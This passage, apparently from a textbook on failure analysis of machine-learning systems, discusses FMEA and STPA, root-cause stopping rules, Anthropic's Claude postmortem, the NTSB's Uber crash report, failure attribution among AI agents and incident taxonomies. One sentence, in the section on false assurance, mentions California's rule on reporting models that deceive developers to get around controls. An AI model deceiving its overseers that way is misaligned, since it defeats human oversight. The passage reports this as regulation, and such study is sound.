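There is little direct evidence of how well these methods work on machine learning. In 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people from six companies who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine-learning systems. The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, then discussed it with the participant for ten minutes. The participants had no expertise in safety engineering, so Rismani and colleagues rightly present the results as first impressions.

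Participants liked the structure of both methods but had trouble with particular steps. For FMEA, one researcher doubted that anyone could divide a large model into functions, because its features have no clear boundaries inside it. Others asked whether the effect column should list losses to the company, the user or society. Participants also noticed that FMEA has no systematic way to examine how people interact with a model.

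They thought STPA dealt better with people and organisations, though some worried that feedback loops would oversimplify social relationships. They expected STPA to need more training and more cooperation between teams. They also asked how either method could work when a model has no defined use, or many different ones.

A year later, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) tried the methods themselves in *Beyond the ML Model*, carrying out three FMEAs and three STPAs on text-to-image systems. They examined how training data is prepared, how the image model is combined with other models, and how artists use the product. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, after workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight developers and evaluators.

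The researchers found functional, social and ethical problems even though they knew little about the model's internals. This is useful evidence that FMEA can find more than broken parts. It is weaker evidence of how well the methods would work in a company, because the same people chose the methods, applied them and judged the results. A stronger test would give one system to several teams, each using a different method, and compare the problems they listed with the failures that users later reported.

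*From Silos to Systems*, which has the same first author, extends the STPA work to three very different systems: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump and an image generator. It finds that the main concepts and steps carry over but need adapting where models are opaque, act independently or produce complex outputs. Covering three systems makes the result more general, but the analysts were still researchers, not product teams.

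The cost of the work could keep many product teams from trying it. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to help with an STPA of an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. The model analysed the losses in a few minutes for less than $2, then merged the hazards into 50 under the researchers' supervision.

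Some hazards were worth finding, such as recommending trails in dangerous conditions. Others added little to the loss they came from. For example, the hazard "system does not support user customization" leads to the loss "lack of personalization". On average, each hazard on the final list replaced about 23 entries on the first, so the first list's total of 1,159 reflects repetition more than the amount of danger.

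Merging can also combine problems that need different controls. One of the 50 hazards covers trails "in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions". A weather warning might protect the hiker, but the sensitive area needs a different control, perhaps closing a path. Hong and colleagues leave such judgements to developers and did not test whether developers without safety training would notice that one row contained two problems.

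## When can a root cause be named?

A team filling in an FMEA looks one level below a failure for its cause, then moves on to the next row. An accident investigator can keep tracing causes further back, because each one has causes of its own. She needs names for the different points in that chain and a reason to stop at one of them.

### The counterfactual test

The **trigger** is the event that set off the failure. In the warehouse accident, it was the worker crouching in dark overalls beside a dark pallet. The **proximate cause** is the cause closest to the failure in time and space, here the detector's answer "no person". Dim light was a contributing factor. The root cause lies further back, perhaps in the shortage of images of crouching people or in the plan that ignored posture. Compagno and Borgo (2024), in *Ontological analysis of malfunctions*, report that engineers also call the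 proximate cause "direct" or "immediate" and expect a root cause to explain the failure more completely.

Investigators check a suspected cause by asking whether the failure would have occurred without it, which is called the **counterfactual test**. The shortage of images passes if a detector trained on more crouching people would have found this worker. The worker's crouch, the label on the bottom shelf and the company's decision to buy the vehicle also pass. So does the worker's decision to come in that day, although no sensible investigator would report it as a cause.

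Compagno and Borgo illustrate the same difficulty with a pushed object. The push seems to be the real cause of the movement, but the object would not have moved if a wall had been in the way, so the absence of a wall was just as necessary. They build on Riichiro Mizoguchi's theory of causation and describe his proposal that the push stands out only because it supplied the last condition when all the others were already in place. This would explain why a trigger attracts so much attention after an accident, although it is no more necessary than the conditions that preceded it.

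The test can also be inconclusive. Suppose the detector misses 4% of crouching workers in bright light and 6% in dim light, and any worker it misses in bright light it would also miss in dim light. Then a third of the misses in dim light would not have happened in bright light, but nobody can tell which ones. The investigator can show that dim light raised the risk of a miss, but not that it caused the miss under investigation.

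If two causes were each enough to produce the accident, neither passes the test. Suppose the brakes had also jammed that morning. The vehicle would still have hit the worker if only the missed detection or only the jam had been removed, so the investigator has to ask what would have happened without either.

### Rules for where to stop

Since so many conditions pass the test, naming a root cause also requires a rule for where to stop. The IEC's standard on root cause analysis, IEC 62740 (2015), sets one by defining a root cause as a causal factor with no predecessor that is relevant for the purpose of the analysis. According to a note in the standard, an event normally has more than one root cause. The detector's supplier and the warehouse's insurer have different purposes, so they can both follow the standard and stop at different causes.

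According to Compagno and Borgo, the philosopher of engineering Luca Del Frate surveyed definitions of root cause and found two main views. On the backward-looking view, the root cause is the most important cause of the failure. On the forward-looking view, it is the cause whose correction would most improve the system in future, which helps separate finding a repair from finding someone to blame. Del Frate tried to reconcile the two views by selecting the cause whose correction is most likely to prevent similar failures.

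Another rule is to stop at the first cause of a fault that lies outside the system under analysis, which Kitamura and Mizoguchi call the *ultimate cause*. If the system is the vehicle, that cause is the planner's omission. If the analyst treats the supplier's whole company as the system, the omission is internal, and she has to look outside the company, perhaps to a customer who never mentioned low shelves.

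Leveson writes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that investigators may stop less deliberately, at a familiar kind of event or where the information runs out. The table applies these rules to the warehouse.

| Where the investigator stops | In the warehouse | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At the part that needs repair | The detector is weak on crouching people | The next detector may come from the same plan |
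| At the first cause outside the system | The planner ignored posture | The answer changes with the boundary |
| At the correction most likely to prevent similar accidents | The supplier has no rule about which poses a plan must cover | The choice rests on a prediction |
| At a familiar explanation | The worker should not have crouched in the aisle | People will still crouch to read low labels |
| Where the evidence runs out | Nobody kept the plan | Better records would have led to another answer |

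A fault and a root cause therefore need not coincide, although some surveys of machine-learning failures treat the terms as synonyms.

Compagno and Borgo define failure, fault and several other terms in formal logic, but they decline to do the same for root cause. Their logic covers only what happened, so it cannot express what a correction would have prevented. The backward-looking view would require them to compare how much each cause contributed, and the example of the pushed object shows how hard that is. They seem right to decline, because the definition still lacks the investigator's purpose.

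### Three faults behind Claude's bad answers

In August and early September 2025, users of Claude, a family of language models, complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three separate bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models. In the table, "the system" means the whole service. A *token* is a word or part of a word, and a model writes by choosing one token after another.

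| | Routing | Corrupted output | Token selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Faulty routing logic | Wrong server configuration | Compiler bug in a shortcut for finding the likeliest tokens |
| Error | A short request is on a server set up for very long inputs | A token that hardly fits the context has a high probability | The likeliest token is missing from the candidates |
| What users saw | Worse answers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious mistakes in code | Worse answers |
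| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
| Share of requests | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Not given | Not given |

The routing bug began on 5 August. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. The worst hour came two days later. Whether this change passes the counterfactual test depends on how the investigator describes the failure. Without the change, some users would still have received bad answers, but the share would probably never have reached 16%.

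About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share of requests affected could still be much lower, because each person sends many. If every message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 messages would have about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. But the messages were not independent, since follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Google's.

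The token-selection bug shows what can happen when engineers name a root cause too early. In December 2024 they noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared when the model should always have chosen it, and they added a workaround. The following August they traced the problem to mismatched numerical precision. The models calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits, so two steps could give different results for which token was most likely.

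The engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the root cause. The workaround had also been hiding a second bug, which sometimes made the shortcut named in the table return completely wrong results. Whether this bug appeared depended on how many requests the chip handled together, and even on whether debugging tools were running.

The mismatch in precision was a real cause, but the engineers' explanation was incomplete. Removing the workaround was safe only if nothing else could make the most likely token disappear. It would have been safer to test the rewritten code without the workaround on many configurations before relying on it, although the tests might also have missed a bug this erratic.

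By 12 September, the plural "root causes" appeared in the incident log in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025). Each of the three bugs needed its own repair. Engineers corrected the routing, restored the server configuration and replaced the shortcut with an exact method.

The problems lasted for weeks because Anthropic's tests missed the decline and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. The tests missed it partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic therefore promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing of the live service. Better tests would not have prevented the bugs, but they might have caught them before most users noticed them. If the goal is to keep future bugs of any kind from reaching users, the weak tests are a better candidate for root cause than any of the three bugs.

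### The probable cause of the Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the sequence of events to the tenth of a second.

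The driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of her movement, so it predicted that she would stand still or travel along the next lane. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The system detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. As designed, it then delayed braking for one second, to avoid violent stops after false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. By then, even the hardest braking that the design allowed could not have prevented the collision, and the designers had ruled out braking hard only to make a collision less severe. The system instead sounded an alert and began to slow the vehicle gradually. The operator had been looking down towards her phone for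 about five of the last six seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the vehicle hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

The NTSB named one probable cause and several contributing factors. The table lists each with any evidence that changing it would have made a difference. The last row adds a condition that the board discussed but listed as neither.

| Condition | NTSB's label | Evidence from the investigation |
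|---|---|---|
| The operator did not watch the road | Probable cause | An attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force |
| Uber assessed risks poorly, supervised operators too little and did not guard against complacency | Contributing factors | The Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, avoided the crash in 17 of 20 simulations |
| The pedestrian, impaired by drugs, crossed away from a crosswalk | Contributing factor | The vehicle would have had to slow down to avoid her |
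| Arizona oversaw testing too little | Contributing factor | No estimate of its effect |
| The software lost track of her and did not expect her to cross there | Neither | In a simulation, later software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash |

The simulations have weaknesses. Volvo and Uber each tested their own system, and Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. Volvo's result is more convincing than Uber's because a British research centre, Thatcham Research, repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy and found that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed a great deal.

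The counterfactual evidence is at least as strong for the braking system as for the operator, so it cannot explain why the NTSB named only her inattention as the probable cause. A likelier explanation is that the NTSB expected a system under development to make mistakes, and the operator was there to catch them. She did not do what her role required, while the software behaved as its designers had specified and reported no failure during the trip. Under this rule, an investigator stops tracing causes on finding that someone or something did not behave as expected.

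The board made six recommendations to the federal road safety agency, the state of Arizona, an association of state vehicle administrators and Uber, and none concerned the operator personally. If a root cause is the one that must be corrected to keep the accident from recurring, the board looked for it in how companies and governments manage tests. A manager who took "probable cause" to mean "root cause" might simply replace the operator. The new operator would still work alone, because Uber had removed the second crew member a few months before the crash, and supervisors would still rarely check the camera facing the operator.

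The NTSB also states that it does not assign fault or blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. "Fault" here means legal responsibility, so the statement does not conflict with the board's criticism of the design.

### Does a complex accident have a single root cause?

Richard Cook, a doctor who studied failures in medicine and other fields, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that accidents in complex systems have no root cause. These systems have many defences, so an accident happens only when several small failures, each harmless alone, combine. In Cook's view, people single out one of them because they want someone or something to blame. Leveson adds that any starting point is arbitrary because an analyst could always go back another step. She also warns that if a company corrects only the named cause, the conditions that produced it remain and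 can lead to an accident that looks quite different.

The Uber case supports both of them. The crash required a distracted operator, disabled emergency braking, and a system that misclassified the pedestrian. Uber's management contributed to all three.

The usual reply is that engineers have to choose what to fix first. A list of 20 contributing factors doesn't help a warehouse manager choose if he can afford only one repair this year. Naming a root cause at least points him to a particular correction and makes somebody responsible for it.

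Repairs need an order, but setting one doesn't require a single root cause. Suppose the vehicle's misses now cause an expected 0.5 injuries a year. A lower speed would cut the share of misses that injure someone from 10% to 4%, which would reduce expected injuries to 0.2 a year. More images would halve the number of misses, which would reduce expected injuries to 0.25 a year.

- With the lower speed alone, they fall to 0.2, a reduction of 60%.
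- With the images alone, they fall to 0.25, a reduction of 50%.
- With both, they fall to 0.1, a reduction of 80%.

The separate reductions add up to 110%, so it makes no sense to say that speed caused 60% of the injuries and the data the rest. The manager can still rank the two repairs. Speed comes first if they cost the same, and images come first if they cost much less. Once he has lowered the speed, the images would prevent only 0.1 more injuries a year, and he may prefer to spend the money on something else.

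Cook and Leveson are therefore right to object to the word "single", but someone must still choose, as their opponents argue. An investigator can satisfy both sides by recommending a first repair, giving her reasons and keeping the other causes on the list. IEC 62740 already allows for this, since it treats multiple root causes as normal.

### Finding the decisive step automatically

Choosing a root cause is harder when several AI agents work on one task, because a developer may have to read more than a hundred steps to find what went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model could do this job, which they call automated failure attribution.

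They start from a counterfactual test. Let τ be the record of a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Replace the mistake that agent i made at step t with a correct action, and call the new run τ^(i,t). The mistake is a *decisive error* if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0.

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest counts as the principal cause. This is a stopping rule for tracing a failure backward, but the earliest mistake is not always the easiest to prevent.

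The definition is hard to apply when two mistakes would each make the task fail. Suppose one agent looks up the wrong year at step 3 and another adds the figures incorrectly at step 8. If correcting either mistake leaves the other in place, the task still fails, and neither is decisive. Zhang and colleagues specify that after a correction, the later actions change "accordingly to ensure correctness". If that includes fixing the addition, the first agent gets all the blame, even though the second agent's mistake would have made the task fail anyway.

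The Who&When benchmark contains failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled most of these systems to suit particular questions. One mature system, Magentic-One, has five specialised agents and was designed by hand. The questions came from two existing tests of practical tasks, such as finding information on the web.

Three experts then labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in 184 failures and explained each choice. They divided the logs among themselves, marked the labels they doubted, discussed those until everyone agreed, and then checked one another's work. This took about 84 hours, or a little under half an hour per failure. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels. The benchmark's correct answers are therefore judgements about what a correction would have done, and a model that disagrees with one is not always wrong.

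A model that read the whole log at once was best at naming the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. A model that read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it detected was best at finding the step, but its average accuracy was 14.2%, less than three percentage points above the roughly 11.6% expected from random guessing. The model that read the whole log did worse than chance at finding steps in the automatically assembled systems.

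Zhang and colleagues also combined the two methods on Magentic-One's failures, first choosing an agent from the whole log and then searching only that agent's steps. This raised step accuracy to 12.3%, compared with 7.9% for reading one step at a time, but used almost nine times as many tokens as a single reading of the log. They ran most of their tests with GPT-4o and also tried the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1. All three are now old, so current models may do better.

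Even weak attribution can help set priorities. All three original methods correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of decisive errors. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve first, even though he should not trust the verdict on any single run. But this kind of attribution covers only agents and steps. If the developer's own vague instruction misled the web-browsing agent, the benchmark has no way to record him as the cause.

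Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *TRUST* that a judge who reads a log as one long transcript tends to blame the last agent that touched the answer, even if that agent received bad information from another. They instead turn the log into a graph of how the agents affected one another, which can also reveal problems between agents, such as a message in the wrong format. They report 70% accuracy in attributing root causes, compared with 54% to 63% for standard methods, and 60% fewer tokens. They also call the attribution deterministic, which should make it easier to audit because the same graph always leads to the same answer. At 70% accuracy, however, three in ten answers would still give the developer the wrong root cause.

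## What damage does inconsistent vocabulary do to failure analysis?

Even when an investigator correctly identifies a root cause, inconsistent vocabulary can lead readers to mistake it for a symptom. Microsoft's *Finding a common language to describe AI security threats* (2019) argued that inconsistent vocabulary limited the usefulness of research on AI failures. Critics have since found inconsistent vocabulary in one of Microsoft's lists.

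### Checking the reported confusions

Pownall and Kanayama (2025) work with AIAAIC, which keeps a public repository of incidents involving AI and algorithms. In *Risks vs. Harms*, they rightly object that a Microsoft taxonomy classifies "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. Microsoft's *Types of harm* lists the phrase in a column headed "Harm", under the larger heading "Risk of injury". The example is an automatic door that does not detect a wheelchair during an evacuation and could trap the person if there is no accessible override button. The failure is that the door does not detect the wheelchair, the missing button is a contributing factor, and the harm is whatever the trapped person suffers. The same column contains employment discrimination, which is a harm, so readers can't tell from the heading what kind of entry to expect.

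Pownall and Kanayama also say that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described an AIAAIC taxonomy of harms as a taxonomy of hazards. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) sets out AIAAIC's nine types of harm, such as physical injury and damage to reputation. People suffer these, so they are not hazards under ISO/IEC's definition.

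The critics' own definitions are also open to challenge. They define risks as negative impacts that "will occur" and harms as damage that has already occurred. The warehouse vehicle has about a 39% chance of injuring someone in a given year, so most years would pass without an injury, even though the risk would be present in all of them. Their definition of harm also conflicts with AIAAIC's taxonomy, which Pownall co-wrote, because its annotators mark each harm as either "actual" or "potential".

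Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), whose company Eticas audits AI systems, say in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that most taxonomies mix harms, the mechanisms by which harms appear, and causes. They give the example of a list that puts "discriminatory outcomes" next to "dataset bias" and "lack of team diversity".

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a large collection of published AI risks, has one taxonomy for causes and another for domains of risk. But *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* points out that one of the domains, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", can also be a cause. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) uses a single list of 14 "failure modes" that includes hallucination, poor training data and malicious use. In dependability terms, poor training data is a fault, malicious use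 is a human act, and hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as facts, describes how a failure appears.

Even people who set out to separate the categories find it difficult. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call "dataset bias" a mechanism but "unrepresentative training data" a cause, although both phrases could describe the shortage of images of people crouching in the warehouse example. They also define risks as "abstract harms", which leaves out probability.

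### Counts that cannot be pooled

In this invented example, two laboratories run chatbots that look up documents before answering. Each has ten incidents in a year, of which five arise from outdated documents, three from vague instructions and two from a software bug. Laboratory A uses the "cause" field in its incident records for what the user saw, while laboratory B uses it for where the problem began.

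| Entry in the "cause" field | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Pooled share | True share of origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated documents | 0 | 5 | 25% | 50% |
| Vague instructions | 0 | 3 | 15% | 30% |
| Software bug | 0 | 2 | 10% | 20% |
| False answer | 8 | 0 | 40% | Not an origin |
| No answer | 2 | 0 | 10% | Not an origin |

Outdated documents caused 10 of the 20 incidents, but the pooled table shows only 5. A manager who reads the table would conclude that "false answer" is the leading cause and might buy a better model, which would still use the outdated documents.

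More data would not correct the mistake. If laboratory A grows and reports 30 incidents the next year, while laboratory B again reports ten, the share for outdated documents falls to 5 in 40, or 12.5%. The problem would seem to have halved, although the mix of causes had not changed. Checking the sum would not reveal the error, because the pooled table has the right total, unlike the flat FMEA list, which counted some failures twice.

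The manager also cannot fix the table by renaming an entry. Five of Laboratory A's eight false answers came from outdated documents and three from vague instructions, so somebody has to reopen the files to separate them.

Abercrombie and colleagues report that two public repositories, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database (AIID), produce inconsistent outputs because they use different taxonomies and definitions of harm. Researchers also disagree about whether the OECD or AIID defines an incident more broadly. Li and colleagues left out the OECD's incident monitor partly because they considered its definition broader than those of AIID and AIAAIC, but Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, call the OECD's definition "more delimited" than AIID's. Both views have some basis, because AIID counts near misses, which the OECD classes as hazards, while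 the OECD's definition covers a series of events as well as a single one.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, combined the three sources in a study of 1,331 incidents involving children. They reclassified every incident with one codebook, which avoids the problem of the two laboratories. But 1,143 of the incidents came from the OECD's monitor, so the monitor's rules about what to collect still shape the totals.

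Two studies can also use the same label but count it differently. Jiao and colleagues gave each incident one main failure mode, while Li and colleagues recorded all that applied, for a total of 557 labels across 499 incidents. Malicious use was recorded for 198 incidents, which is about 40% of the incidents but 36% of the labels, and someone comparing the two studies would have to know which share to use.

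### Remedies aimed at the wrong link

In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues code the main failure mode as a "general robustness and reliability failure". A school official who saw only this label would probably ask for a better detector. But in their discussion, Jiao and colleagues call the detector's error ordinary and attribute the severity to what happened next. There was no human confirmation step before the armed response, so the school could reduce the danger by changing its procedure without replacing the detector.

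Mixed lists cause similar trouble for auditors. Galdon Clavell and colleagues explain that an auditor needs to know which outcome to measure, which mechanisms to test and which causes to correct. If "dataset bias" is the only entry for a hiring tool, the auditor might check whether the training data contains enough women. But the tool could reject qualified women because it learned from biased decisions, and the auditor would find that harm only by measuring their rejection rate.

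Eticas uses separate terms for two kinds of personal data leak, which lets it score their severity differently. It calls the leak disclosure when a model reveals data that someone entered during use, and memorisation when the model repeats data from its training. Memorisation gets the highest severity score once the model reveals the data in 30% of trials, but the threshold for disclosure is 60%, because a user who typed the data in has some awareness of the exposure. The repairs would probably differ too, since removing names from the training data doesn't protect names that users type in later.

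### False assurance

The Eticas entry for leaked data also lists contamination between customers, in which one customer's data reaches another, but the auditors have not yet attached a test to it. Readers can see that the test is missing because the entry lists this mechanism separately. If the auditors had written only "data leakage: tested", a customer could reasonably have assumed that they had covered all the ways data can leak.

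A narrow idea of failure can also make a system look safer than it is. Jiao and colleagues describe a 14-year-old who formed a relationship over several months with a chatbot on Character.AI and then died by suicide. They observe that such an interaction can end in harm even if no single message crosses a safety threshold. A developer who defines failure as a harmful answer could test thousands of answers and find no failure. Testing whole conversations would be more likely to reveal the problem. The case illustrates this gap in testing, but it does not show that a definition misled the company. Jiao and colleagues do not claim to have established causes from incident reports.

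Reports to governments could mislead in the same way. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, even when no one is harmed. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the EU's definition of a "serious incident" relies mainly on harm that has occurred and leaves out near misses. A company could therefore report a critical safety incident in California and truthfully report no serious incidents in the EU for the same event.

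### Misplaced responsibility

Pownall and Kanayama argue that companies can deflect accountability by talking about risk instead of harm, because this makes existing damage sound speculative. This is plausible, but they give no case in which a company escaped a duty by calling a harm a risk. The choice of a failure mode offers clearer examples.

When a lawyer files court papers citing cases that a chatbot invented, Li and colleagues label the incident both "hallucination" and "improper use", because the model produced the false information and the lawyer did not check it. They consider both failures necessary for the harm. If a form has room for only one failure mode, the clerk's choice of label directs attention to either the developer or the lawyer.

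In such cases, Jiao and colleagues record only the most proximal failure. This rule probably favours blaming users, since use comes after design, development and release. Li and colleagues also looked for proximal failures but allowed several per incident. They found failures related to use in 301 of their 499 incidents, but acknowledge that companies have little reason to report problems in design and testing. The finding that most reported incidents come from use may therefore partly reflect the focus on proximal failures and companies' underreporting.

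A case from Almendralejo, Spain, shows why labels matter. In 2023, students used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images, which then circulated in messaging groups. Jiao and colleagues define a failure mode as the way a system departs from its intended function, but they classify this case as "malicious use", even though the app seems to have done what it was made to do. That label directs attention to the students, but the students could not carry out the remedies that Jiao and colleagues recommend, which are to restrict what such tools can generate and to verify the consent of the people depicted.

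### How often do people agree on a label?

If vocabulary is unclear, two people who read the same incident should often label it differently. Researchers measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% and chance would produce 50%, κ is 0.6. Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa are similar scores that also work for more than two people. On all three, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By Krippendorff's convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, while one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones.

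Several studies of AI failures and harms report such scores. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues worked with six expert annotators on more than 200 tasks to develop MAST, a taxonomy of failures in groups of AI agents. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged transcripts of agents working together, including whether the agents had confirmed information with one another. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers assigned root causes to incidents in services that run AI models. In *Farsight* (2024), seven raters judged harms that people had imagined while planning AI products.

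| Source | What people judged | Annotators and material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Harm category | Two people, 150 incidents | 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Failure mode | The same | 0.67 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Whether the harm was only a plausible worst case | The same | 0.58 |
| Cemri and colleagues | Failure mode | Experts, 14 modes | 0.88 |
| *The Collaboration Tax* | Whether agents confirmed information | Four experts | 0.40 |
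| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Root cause | 31 of 156 incidents, four categories | 0.89 |
| *Farsight* | Likelihood of a harm | Three of seven raters for each of 895 harms | 0.14 |
| *Farsight* | Severity of a harm | The same | 0.09 |

The scores come from different tasks, so they cannot be ranked against each other. Jiao and colleagues' annotators agreed slightly more often about the harm than about the failure mode, perhaps because news reports are usually clearer about what happened than why. The annotators had particular trouble distinguishing improper use from malicious use, which matters when determining whether a user was careless or meant to do harm. Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failure modes as provisional.

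Agreement scores tend to be high when the labellers have prepared. Before the engineers labelled the service incidents, two of them tried the rulebook on about a fifth of the cases, settled their disagreements and revised the rules. A score of 0.89 therefore shows that engineers can apply four well-prepared categories consistently, but not that engineers at another company, with their own idea of a root cause, would choose the same categories.

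The lowest scores, from *Farsight*, are for likelihood and severity, the two components of risk. Even with a shared list of names for harms, people may agree that a harm is "employment discrimination" and still disagree about how severe or likely it is.

Small samples can make agreement look better than it is. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), an outside engineer and the author agreed on all 20 incidents they both classified, giving a kappa of 1.00. Even if people disagreed on 14% of such incidents, a sample of 20 would show perfect agreement about one time in twenty. The engineer had written a related paper, so the result may not hold for people new to the subject.

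Testing by the people who wrote the definitions has a similar weakness. Between February and April 2024, AIAAIC's working group produced over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents in nine rounds, using Krippendorff's alpha to find disputed categories, which it then revised. This is a sensible way to improve a taxonomy, but Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the group had yet tested it.

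When a language model labels risks, an apparent mistake may come from overlapping categories. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to classify risks that people had already labelled for the MIT repository, and it matched the human labels 83% of the time. One of the mismatched risks was the use of a system for a purpose its creators did not intend. People had labelled it as system failures and limitations, while GPT-4o chose malicious use. Rao and colleagues concluded that many of the mismatches were not necessarily errors, because both categories fitted.

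The closest evidence that better definitions help comes from *HarmPot* (2024), a study of how much real-world harm social media posts might cause. In the first round, three annotators labeled each of about 500 items, and their agreement was only 0.25. After the researchers merged overlapping categories, added some new ones and clarified the instructions, agreement rose to 0.53. The annotators may also have improved with practice, so the clearer categories may not explain the whole increase.

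All of this is indirect evidence about failure analysis. Even if everyone at laboratory A agreed that the "cause" was a false answer, the pooled table would still be wrong. Researchers could test the effect directly by giving the same incident files to two groups of analysts, one using shared definitions and the other using each analyst's usual terms, and comparing the causes they found and the repairs they chose. Ideally, the incidents would have known causes, such as faults the researchers had introduced themselves.

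### The case for several vocabularies

Some of the variety in vocabulary is deliberate. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish definitions from taxonomies. A legal definition determines who must report what, so conflicting definitions create friction and someone eventually has to reconcile them. Several taxonomies, though, can be useful together because they answer different questions.

AIID, for example, hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. One records the harm, and another records the system's goal, its technology and the technical cause of the failure. The second also lets annotators mark a label as "known" or only "potential", so they don't have to present a guess as a finding. But nobody has applied any of these taxonomies to the whole database.

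A specialised list can also leave out important cases for good reason. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three language models to sort 6,639 incidents by the security weaknesses of language-model applications. Under its rules, a biased hiring tool is "out of scope". The exclusion matters little to a security engineer looking for weaknesses to repair, but the same counts would badly mislead a regulator who used them to measure discrimination.

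People who favour local vocabularies therefore recommend translation. *List of Harms*, a page that adapts Microsoft's list, puts hazards and harms in separate columns. It classes "inadequate testing" as a hazard and "injury" as the harm, which removes the confusion about fail-safes while keeping the list.

Rao and colleagues translated labels on a larger scale, putting risks from developers' documentation, risks from the MIT repository and incidents from AIID into common categories. This allowed a comparison that the original labels did not. Researchers concentrated on governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together accounted for fewer than 15% of the incidents. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share, but neither developers nor researchers paid much attention to them.

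Terms from different frameworks often match only approximately. Galdon Clavell and colleagues link their categories to 18 outside frameworks and grade each link as exact, close, broader, narrower or merely related. Four of the seven links for leaked personal data are exact, but of the ten for unequal treatment of protected groups, nine are close and one is to a broader category. Eticas's own reviewers made these judgements, but users can at least see from the grades that they shouldn't add up the counts as if the terms were identical.

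A translator also needs records with enough detail. Laboratory A's "false answer" can't be translated into "outdated documents" because that field doesn't show where the problem began. The two laboratories could keep their own words if both recorded what the user saw and where the problem began in separate fields. Laboratory A might still say "false answer" where laboratory B says "hallucination", but its entries for outdated documents would appear in the count.

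## What fault models exist for machine-learning systems?

A **fault model** lists types of fault and, for each one, where it can arise, what activates it and what error it then produces. Engineers can use this information to follow the error and see whether it becomes a failure. The two laboratories' incident records are less detailed. A catalogue that only names faults can help people talk about problems, but testers can't use it to work out what to change in the system or what to look for afterwards.

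### From a flipped bit to a failure

Hardware has the simplest fault models. Radiation or a change in temperature can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. This could happen in the computer that runs the warehouse detector.

- *Location:* the bit belongs to one of the detector's weights.
- *Activation:* the detector reads that weight while it processes an image.
- *Error:* the calculation continues with a wrong number.
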